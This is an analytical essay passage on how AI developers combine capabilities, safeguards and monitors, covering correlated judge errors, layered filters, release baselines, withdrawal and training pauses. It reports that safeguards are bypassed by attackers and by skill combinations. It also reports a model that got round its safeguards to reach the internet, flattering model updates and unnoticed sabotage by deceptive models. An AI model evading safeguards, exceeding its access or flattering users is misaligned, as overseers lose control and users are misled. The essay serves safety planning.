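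The average also covers large differences between models. With both skills installed, the rate was 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4 percent for GPT-5.4, 48.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 91.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4. A developer that had tested the two skills with GPT-5.4 and then moved to GPT-5.5 would have gone from a small joint harm to a large one without changing either skill. A value of I measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

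An apparent safeguard can also contribute to a joint harm. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, five models installed harmful software in an average of 1.1 percent of trials. The rate rose to 83.9 percent when a skill that appeared to carry out security reviews had first approved the software. That skill would pass the no-added-harm test if the developer tested it before the agent could install anything.

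### Filters on the same traffic

Suppose 100 harmful events reach two independent filters that each miss 10 percent. The first filter stops 90, and the second stops 9 of the remaining 10. The second would have stopped 90 on its own, so the filters are substitutes.

The two filters would still be substitutes if their mistakes were correlated. As long as the events are fixed and neither filter affects the other's verdicts, together they prevent the harm from every event that at least one of them catches. This is a coverage problem, like the one with eight hazards, and coverage is always submodular. Correlation changes only how quickly the gains shrink. If the correlation between the two filters' misses is ρ, both miss 1 + 9ρ events out of 100, so the second filter stops 9(1 − ρ) more. With a correlation of 0.4, it stops 5.4 more instead of 9.

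Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested almost exactly this case, using 560 agent actions that a safety system should block. One AI judge missed 59 of them (10.5 percent). A second AI judge with the same miss rate caught 30 of those 59, so the two together missed 5.2 percent. Two judges with independent errors would have missed 1.1 percent. Fixed rules that search the text for patterns missed 13.4 percent on their own but caught 52 of the first judge's 59 misses. The rules and the first judge together missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

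The rules did much worse outside the areas they were written for, missing 53 percent of the actions in one outside collection. Adding rules for cloud services reduced their overall miss rate from 13.4 to 10 percent. But the new rules caught nothing more in a system that already had the original rules and any three of the judges. A developer that evaluated the new rules alone would therefore have counted an improvement that this system didn't gain.

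Using models from different developers seems to help less than using different methods. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read 15 models' verdicts on factual claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. How often both models accept a false claim depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors, so a less similar partner may not help if it makes more mistakes.

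Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluated combinations of safeguards on attempts by human testers to get past them. Combining a separate AI classifier that reads the conversation with a small detector that reads the protected model's internal activity worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The predictions of the classifier and the detector were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers.

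Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops being useful. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges and concluded that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

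Adding a second AI judge may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Better judges each miss less, but when their mistakes are more alike, the second catches a smaller share of what the first missed.

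### Safeguards that affect each other

The coverage argument assumes that safeguards don't interfere with one another, but some do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked them separately and together. The full set refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Only 60 of those requests had been refused by at least one safeguard on its own, so combining the safeguards created 23 new refusals. A developer therefore can't always account for a safeguard by subtracting a fixed amount from B.

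Combining the safeguards also gave less protection than the separate tests suggested. The strongest safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, let through only 3 percent of attacks on its own. The other six together let through 57 percent, compared with the 47 percent expected from their separate results. The best of those six let through 65 percent on its own, so the other five added some protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two safeguards did on its own.

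Two safeguards can have correlated failures even if they work differently. Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguards, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. This explained a much smaller share on a model that refused more readily, so the figures may not carry over to today's leading systems.

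### Barriers on separate routes

Safeguards that filter the same traffic are substitutes, but safeguards that block separate routes can be complements. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, half through a company's app and half through its interface for programmers, and a fraction s of the attackers on a closed route switch to the other. Closing one route stops 50(1 − s) attempts. Closing the other as well stops the remaining 50(1 + s), which is more if any attackers switch.

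If nobody switches routes, the barriers' effects add up, but any switching makes the barriers complements. If everyone switches, closing one route stops none of the 100 attempts, and closing both stops them all. The submodularity ratio of this pair is 1 − s, where s is the share who switch. If 80 percent switch, the ratio is 0.2, and choosing one step at a time guarantees only 18 percent of the best value.

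A developer using the net-benefit test may then leave both routes open. Suppose the loss from each barrier equals the harm from 20 successful attempts. If 80 percent of blocked attempts switch to the other route, one barrier alone prevents only 10 and fails the test. Both barriers together would prevent 100, which outweighs a combined loss equivalent to 40.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that switching matters, although the researchers varied the method of attack, not the route. Their strongest safeguard let through 3 percent of attempts by one automated attack but 19 percent by another, which made only a thirtieth as many tries per request. A developer that had tested the safeguard against only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the protection. Yang's result for rules and judges has a similar weakness, because nobody was trying to defeat them. An attacker who knew the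 rules could write an action that none of them matched, leaving only the judge to stop it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) addresses the same question for techniques that make the models themselves safe. It argues for using several techniques because none is reliable enough alone, but how much combining them helps depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances.

### Whether capabilities are separate items

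So far, we have assumed that a developer can deploy or withhold each capability in the list E. That is true of tools and permissions, since a company can switch off an agent's access to email without changing anything else. It is less clearly true of abilities a model acquires in training.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single weighted combination of scores accounts for 79.4 percent of the variation among leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. If one factor explained all the variation, a developer could choose only how capable to make a model overall, not which capabilities to give it.

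Other analyses find more than one capability factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though comprehension was moderately correlated with each of the other two. *AGC-Bench* (2026) identifies a creativity factor across 83 models that remains after controlling for reasoning ability.

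These studies compare models that companies chose to build, and most companies try to improve many abilities at once. So none of the studies shows directly whether a developer can leave out one ability while improving the others. Height and weight are correlated among adults, but a person can still lose weight without becoming shorter. To find out whether one ability can be left out, a developer would have to try building a model without it.

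In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, the files that let anyone run or modify the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

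The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model differs from its predecessor mainly in the later stages of training, where Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the gain in hacking ability therefore probably came from general training that Moonshot did not want to give up. Moonshot still called the result its most capable open-weight model of its size, as Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports.

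So hacking was partly separable from the model's other abilities, but Moonshot could not leave it out the way a developer can leave out an email tool. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing ability back in. A company that keeps its weights private can leave the ability in the model and use a filter to block it, but the separation then depends on how well the filter works.

If capabilities mostly arrive together, a developer has fewer choices but planning is easier. With three candidate models and five safeguards, for example, there are only 256 possible sets. However, developing helpful AI abilities before dangerous ones would be harder.

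### Evidence for each position and the missing measurements

The evidence for taking one step at a time is strongest for filters that examine the same traffic. These filters are substitutes, and a developer can measure how much each new one adds to those already in use. Single steps can also work when tools cause harm in combination, if the developer tests the whole system at each step, though they may still lead to a dead end.

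The case for planning ahead is stronger where a safeguard is useful only with a particular capability, as a monitor is. Spera's counts suggest that tools often depend on each other too, and barriers on separate routes are complements to the extent that attackers switch between routes. But the Kimi case suggests that a planner can't freely choose which capabilities to release.

These studies can't settle the case for small bundles because they mostly tested pairs. Three of Wang and colleagues' ten dangerous combinations contain three abilities, but each of those combinations also contains a dangerous pair from the same list. Their scanner could not have found a harm that required three separate skills.

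Better evidence about filters would be easy to collect. If a developer runs every filter on every event and records all the results, it can calculate the protection from any subset of filters without further tests. For example, one set of records covers all 32 subsets of five filters. This works only while the events stay the same and the filters don't affect one another.

If attackers can change their methods, the developer needs to run a real experiment. It would compare four deployments: one with neither safeguard, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. It would let attackers choose their route in each and measure both harm and benefit. If about 10 percent of attempts succeed, 3,600 attempts per deployment would estimate the interaction in harm with a standard error of about one percentage point. That is 14,400 attempts for one pair of safeguards, and the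 developer would have to repeat the test with other models and other safeguards in place to see whether the sign of the interaction changes.

The equivalent test for capabilities is to train a model with and without the material in question, changing nothing else, and compare the two versions on both the dangerous ability and the useful ones. Moonshot's two hacking scores, which differ by 9.5 points, cover only the dangerous ability. The comparison also needs to measure how much general coding ability the model lost to produce that difference.

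## Shifting baselines, several developers, learning and withdrawal

Most of the comparisons so far have involved a single developer that knows the value of each set of items, or can find it by testing, and never withdraws anything it releases. Real developers release capabilities for years alongside competitors, learn from each release, and can sometimes withdraw one.

### Small risks that add up

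Suppose each release adds an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, and the developer approves each one because the increase over the last seems tolerable. Over twenty releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, a risk the developer might well have refused at the start. Under a 5 percent limit on the total risk, the developer would have stopped after five releases.

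This calculation assumes that each release poses a risk only briefly, but the danger may last as long as the product is in use. If the developer makes one release a year and each permanently adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster, that chance reaches 20 percent in the twentieth year. The chance of at least one disaster over those 20 years is about 90 percent.

A strict no-added-harm test would reject all these releases, but real tests can't detect very small increases in harm. Suppose a safety team measures how often a model takes unauthorised actions and can't detect a rise of less than two percentage points. If the team compares each model only with the previous one, the rate could climb from 1 percent to almost 41 percent over twenty releases without the team detecting any change. The team would detect this rise by the second release if it compared each model with the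 first.

A fixed baseline goes out of date. A model that gives people nothing they can't already get elsewhere may still look dangerous compared with the tools of several years ago. Using rivals' current products as the baseline avoids this, but then the baseline moves whenever a rival takes a bigger risk.

### The baselines that companies use

The leading companies use all three kinds of comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with EU and Californian law, includes a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has a similar baseline for novel weapons. The test is whether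 a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would have to recruit if it had "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

These baselines determine how dangerous a company considers a model's abilities, but the decision to release the model depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework sets a harm ceiling. The company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough further protection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, also sets one. A company that signs the code may proceed with a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company sets out and justifies itself.

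The code also lets a developer skip some outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, which limits how far the baseline can drift over a series of near-equal comparisons.

Anthropic distinguishes between the absolute risk from its models and their marginal risk. In a marginal risk analysis, Anthropic argues that its own risks are relatively lower "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive needs the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk,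 even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

Anthropic's policy used to rely more on absolute limits. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had presented some of its current recommendations for the whole industry as commitments it would keep on its own. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

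OpenAI has made a more limited allowance for rivals. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two companies both followed this rule, the one with stricter safeguards could relax them towards the other's level, but the other could not then use that as a reason to relax its own further.

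The framework can also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring was adding about 20 percent to computing costs. A ceiling that the company can raise whenever a model reaches it would not limit the total. Still, a company may have good reasons to revise a ceiling as a model approaches it, since that is when the company learns most about the danger.

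### When a rival's product is the right comparison

Whether a company should measure its risk against its rivals' depends on how the harms from their models combine. Suppose a model would let criminals do 5 units of harm, and they need only one such model. The first company to release one adds 5 units and the second adds none, so the second company's marginal risk analysis is correct when it finds no added harm. But if ten companies have released equivalent models, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would prevent no harm, although withdrawing all ten would prevent 5 units. The industry therefore can't use comparisons between rivals to judge whether any of the models should have been released.

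Harm from accidents, by contrast, adds up across models. If each company's model independently does 5 units of harm by exceeding its instructions, ten models do 50. A second company that releases its model because it is no worse than the first company's model doubles the harm. So the marginal argument is much stronger for misuse that people could carry out with any of several models than for harm that a model does by itself.

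### Developers that choose separately

With several developers, even a company that plans perfectly controls only its own releases. Vetta showed in 2002 how much value this can lose when contributions are substitutes. Each developer chooses an action, and V is the total value to everyone of their combined actions. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer could get a larger reward by changing only its own choice.

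If V is submodular and adding an action never lowers it, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best total, provided the rewards meet two conditions:

- each developer's reward is at least its contribution, meaning the amount by which V would fall if it did nothing;
- the rewards of all the developers add up to no more than V.

For the proof, let A be the equilibrium and O the best set of choices. Adding A to O can't lower V, so V(O) is at most V(A) plus the gain from adding O to A. By submodularity, that gain is at most the sum of what each developer's action in O would contribute if it replaced the developer's current action. By the first condition, each developer's reward for switching would be at least that contribution. Since A is an equilibrium, each developer's current reward is at least its reward for switching. These current rewards add up to no more than V(A), so V(O) ≤ 2V(A).

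The loss can be as large as half of the best possible total. Suppose company 1 can build a defence against either stolen passwords or malicious code, each worth 1, while company 2 can only build the password defence. If both build the password defence and company 1 gets all the credit because it is better known, company 1 gains nothing by switching. The total is then 1, but it would be 2 if company 1 built the defence against malicious code.

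The bound no longer holds when the companies' safeguards are complements. Suppose attackers can use either company's product and will switch to whichever is unprotected. Each company can build a barrier or fix a minor fault worth 1. Two barriers together prevent 100 units of harm, but one alone prevents none, and the companies share the credit equally. Each cell shows the rewards of companies 1 and 2.

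| | Company 2 builds a barrier | Company 2 fixes a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 builds a barrier | 50 and 50 | 0 and 1 |
| Company 1 fixes a fault | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If both companies fix minor faults, neither wants to change, because a company that built a barrier alone would see its reward fall from 1 to 0. The total is then 2, which is 2 percent of the best possible total, and that percentage tends to zero as the barriers become more valuable. Vetta's conditions can't both hold here. When both barriers are in place, removing either would lose all 100 units, so each company would have to receive at least 100, and the rewards would add up to at least 200, twice the total.

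Building both barriers is also an equilibrium, so the companies only need to coordinate on it. One way is for each to make a conditional promise. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay development until it does. But if every company promised only to follow the others, they could all keep their promises without building any barriers. One company has to move first, or a regulator has to require both barriers at once. Anthropic has also committed to wait for a strong safety argument if it is clearly in the lead, which partly solves the problem of who moves first.

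Vetta's second condition also fails when companies profit at other people's expense. If a release earns its developer 6 units and does 10 units of harm to the public, V is −4 and the rewards exceed it. Making the developer pay for the harm would lower its reward to −4, equal to V, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. The bound also doesn't cover developers that keep reacting to one another and never reach an equilibrium.

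### Learning from each release

The strongest argument for single steps is that a developer can use the results of one release to choose the next. Suppose it can deploy two of three safeguards. Two are experimental monitors, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being able to catch stolen passwords, and catching them is worth 10. The third is a filter for malicious code, which is certain to work and worth 4. The best choice in advance is one monitor and the filter, with an expected value of 5 + 4 = 9. But a developer that deploys one monitor and waits for the result can average 9.5. If the monitor works, it adds the filter, for a total of 14. If not, it tries the other monitor, which has an expected value of 5.

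The right standard for such a developer is the best policy, which specifies what to deploy next after every possible series of results. Writing one out is a lot of work, because even with only two possible results per release, a policy for ten releases has up to 1,023 decision points.

In 2011, Golovin and Krause gave a condition under which the developer can ignore almost all of them. Value is adaptively submodular if an item's expected gain, given the results so far, never rises as more results come in. If the expected gain is also never negative, a developer that always deploys the item with the largest expected gain, given the results so far, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best policy's expected value for the same number of items. The proof is the 1978 averaging argument with expected gains in place of known ones.

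In the example, taking one step at a time leads to the best policy. The second monitor's expected gain starts at 5. It stays at 5 if the first monitor fails and falls to 0 if the first one works, so it never rises.

When results are independent, the benefit of learning is limited. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that if value is monotone and submodular for every possible set of results, the best set chosen in advance also achieves at least 63 percent of the best policy's expected value. In the example, it achieves 95 percent.

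Learning can be worth far more when one item's results reveal something about the others. Suppose exactly one of ten safeguards works against a new kind of attack, and nobody knows which. Deploying the one that works is worth 10. The developer could also run a pilot study that prevents no harm but identifies the right safeguard. With two steps, the best policy is to run the pilot and then deploy that safeguard, for a value of 10. A developer that looks only at the next step skips the pilot, because its immediate gain is 0 while each safeguard has an expected gain of 1. It tries two safeguards instead, for an expected total of 2, which is one fifth of the best value. This fraction tends to zero as the number of candidates and the prize grow.

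Adaptive submodularity fails here because the pilot raises the right safeguard's expected gain from 1 to 10. The pilot supplies only information, but it still complements the safeguards. Learning is therefore a reason to release items one at a time, but not always a reason to judge each one by its immediate gain. A developer may need to choose some early releases for what it will learn from them.

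### Weitzman's rule

In one kind of search, a developer can account exactly for what it will learn without planning the whole sequence. Weitzman described this problem in 1979 using closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown prize, and finding one prize gives no information about the others. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. A developer faces this problem when it tests several designs for one monitor and will deploy only the best.

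Weitzman's rule gives each box a reserve price, σ. This is the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would be just worth the cost c. If X is the value of the unknown prize, σ solves

E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c.

The searcher opens boxes from highest to lowest reserve price and stops when the best prize so far is at least as large as the reserve price of every unopened box. No other policy has a higher expected value.

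Suppose testing a design costs 1. A cautious design is certain to be worth 6, while an ambitious one has a 20 percent chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing. The cautious design has the larger expected gain, 5 compared with 3. But its reserve price is 5, while the ambitious one's is 15, since 0.2 × (20 − 15) = 1. Under Weitzman's rule, the developer therefore tests the ambitious design first and the cautious one only if the ambitious one fails, for an expected value of 7. Testing the cautious design first and then the ambitious one gives 6.8, because the developer always runs both tests instead of skipping the second one 20 percent of the time.

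We can see why the rule is optimal by imagining an insurer that pays for every test and takes any value the deployed design has above its reserve price. The insurer at best breaks even on average, because the expected excess equals the cost of the test, so the developer does at least as well with the insurer as without. The insured developer keeps at most the deployed design's capped value, which is the smaller of its value and its reserve price. Its expected result therefore can't exceed the average of the largest capped value among the designs, and Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. In the example, the cautious design's capped value is 5, and the ambitious one's is 15 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the limit is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

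Prerequisites complicate this because a box may be worth opening only because it lets the developer open another. Suppose some infrastructure costs 2 and is worth nothing alone, but the developer needs it to run a test. The test costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of finding a design worth 20. The infrastructure would come last if judged separately, but the two steps together cost 3 and have a reserve price of 14, since 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 3. This is just below the ambitious design's 15 and well above the cautious design's 5.

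*Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Fusco, Lazos and Leonardi, 2020) shows that a developer can still compute an optimal rule of this kind quickly when the prerequisites form a tree, meaning each box has at most one direct prerequisite. For more general networks of prerequisites, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard.

The rule also assumes that the boxes are independent and that the searcher must open a box before taking its prize. Real tests of AI models often violate independence, because a deception problem in one model makes the same problem more likely in another model built the same way. If opening a box can itself cause harm, the developer has to include the expected harm in c.

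### Exploring only where it is safe

A developer may be unwilling to take any step that could be unsafe, even to learn something. Machine learning researchers have developed methods for this situation. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. It starts from a setting known to be safe and tests a new setting only if results from nearby settings show it must also be safe. To do this, it needs a limit, L, on how much safety can change over a given distance between settings.

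Suppose a developer can choose how much freedom to give an agent, from level 0 to level 8, and each level's benefit equals its number. A level's safety margin is the harm ceiling minus the harm at that level. The developer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 from one level to the next, but it learns the actual margins only by testing.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
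| Safety margin | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A margin of 2 at level 0 proves that levels 1 and 2 are safe. Testing level 1 then proves that level 3 is safe. But level 3 has no margin, so nothing the developer has tested can prove that level 4 is safe, and in fact it isn't. The developer stops at level 3 with a benefit of 3. Level 8 is safer than any level the developer tested and has a benefit of 8, but no series of provably safe steps leads there.

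Safety could recover like this if people stopped watching the agent closely at level 4 but the automatic controls replacing them worked well only from level 5. Partly automated cars raise a similar concern, since drivers may stop paying attention before the car can manage without them.

SafeOpt's guarantee reflects this limit. If its assumptions hold, with high probability SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and gets as close as the developer likes to the best setting reachable through provably safe steps. The guarantee doesn't extend to the best safe setting overall. This is the same problem as the valley between two peaks, which more testing on the near side doesn't help to cross.

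The limit L is also hard to justify for AI tools. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, adding one skill raised the rate of harm by about 32 percentage points. If one step can change harm that much, a developer with a margin of 10 points can't certify any neighbouring set without testing it. To justify a tighter limit, the developer would have to rely on knowledge of how the tools work.

Some steps are safe to take but leave the developer with no safe next step. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this problem in 2016 with a method for robots exploring unknown ground. Their robot enters a new place only if it can show that the place is safe and that it can return. For example, it won't drive down a slope that it can't climb back up, even if the bottom is safe.

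### Withdrawing a release

A developer can treat the ability to undo a release in the same way. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to offer a new model for a year, and the model is equally likely to be worth 4 a month or −6 a month. The expected value is −1 a month, or −12 over the year, so the model fails the net-benefit test. But if the developer can tell after one month which case it is in and withdraw a bad model, the expected value is 0.5 × 48 − 0.5 × 6 = 21. The option to withdraw adds 33, so releasing the model on trial passes the test.

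A trial can be worthwhile even if withdrawal isn't certain. If the developer succeeds in withdrawing a bad model with probability w, the trial is worth 21 − 33(1 − w), which is positive when w is above about 36 percent. However, w must include the chance that the developer notices the problem. If it notices half the time and can then withdraw the model 70 percent of the time, w is only 35 percent, and the trial isn't worthwhile. Noticing matters especially for deceptive models. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that irreversible sabotage by an AI model would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company.

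Companies do withdraw releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so w is close to zero for the model itself. In the example, the expected value returns to −12.

Even a release that passes the net-benefit test may be better postponed if the developer can't undo it. Suppose the bad case is worth −3 a month instead of −6. Publishing the weights immediately then has an expected value of 6 over the year. Offering the model on the developer's own computers for a month first, and publishing the weights only if the results are good, has an expected value of 0.5 × 48 − 0.5 × 3 = 22.5. More generally, Arrow and Fisher argued in 1974, using the example of building on natural land, that when a decision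 is irreversible and better information is on the way, the chance to use that information is a reason to wait.

Withdrawal can also correct some of the step-by-step rule's mistakes. In the earlier example of a general-purpose model that made ten harmless tools redundant, the rule reached a V of 1.1 when 10 was possible. The tools still pass the net-benefit test after the model is in use, because adding them doesn't lower V. Once all ten are in place, withdrawing the model removes 8.9 units of harm and no benefit, so V rises to 10.

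Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák proved a guarantee for this idea in 2007. Suppose V is submodular and never negative, and the developer may deploy any set. The developer adds or withdraws one item at a time until no such change increases V, then compares the result with the set of all the items it left out. The better of the two is worth at least a third as much as the best plan. But a sufficiently dangerous set of AI capabilities would violate the assumption that V is never negative. The developer may also never have tested the set of left-out items.

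Withdrawing a model does not undo harm that has already happened. If the model helped an attacker find a flaw in a power grid, the attacker still knows about the flaw after the company shuts the model down.

### Time between steps

Learning and withdrawal both take time. If a kind of harm usually takes six months to become visible and a company makes a release every month, it will have made five or six more releases, each judged against a faulty baseline, before it discovers the problem. A pause between steps can therefore be worthwhile even if the next release is no safer.

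Anthropic introduced several pauses in November 2026, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident led to the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

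Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Each model helps to build the next, so this is a pause between two steps in a chain. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

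Anthropic is postponing one training run by 42 days, but its research continues in the meantime, so the delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model of AI progress puts the median delay to those capabilities at only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

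Waiting periods have a larger estimated effect because they apply to every new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Its results are in the last column of the table, next to Lifland's median estimates for two earlier milestones.

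| Wait before each new model can be used in AI research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates depend heavily on one model of AI progress, and they assume that companies comply with the wait throughout the period of rapid automation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

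A measure that barely affects the timing of dangerous capabilities can still affect how well prepared the developer is for its next step. Six weeks of work on security and alignment may make the next training run safer even if it does not postpone later ones. According to ABC News, Amodei considers the delay a substantial concession because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

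Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, it would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much a developer can learn between steps. Amodei expects careful choices to make the risks very small, while Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence.

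Two weeks is also short compared with the time outside testing can take. The AI Security Institute published its worrying results on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's release. The right wait also depends on how fast development is moving. METR, a nonprofit that had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, keeping the same number of days between models would make each step about twice as large, while keeping the steps the same size would leave Anthropic about half as long to learn from each one.
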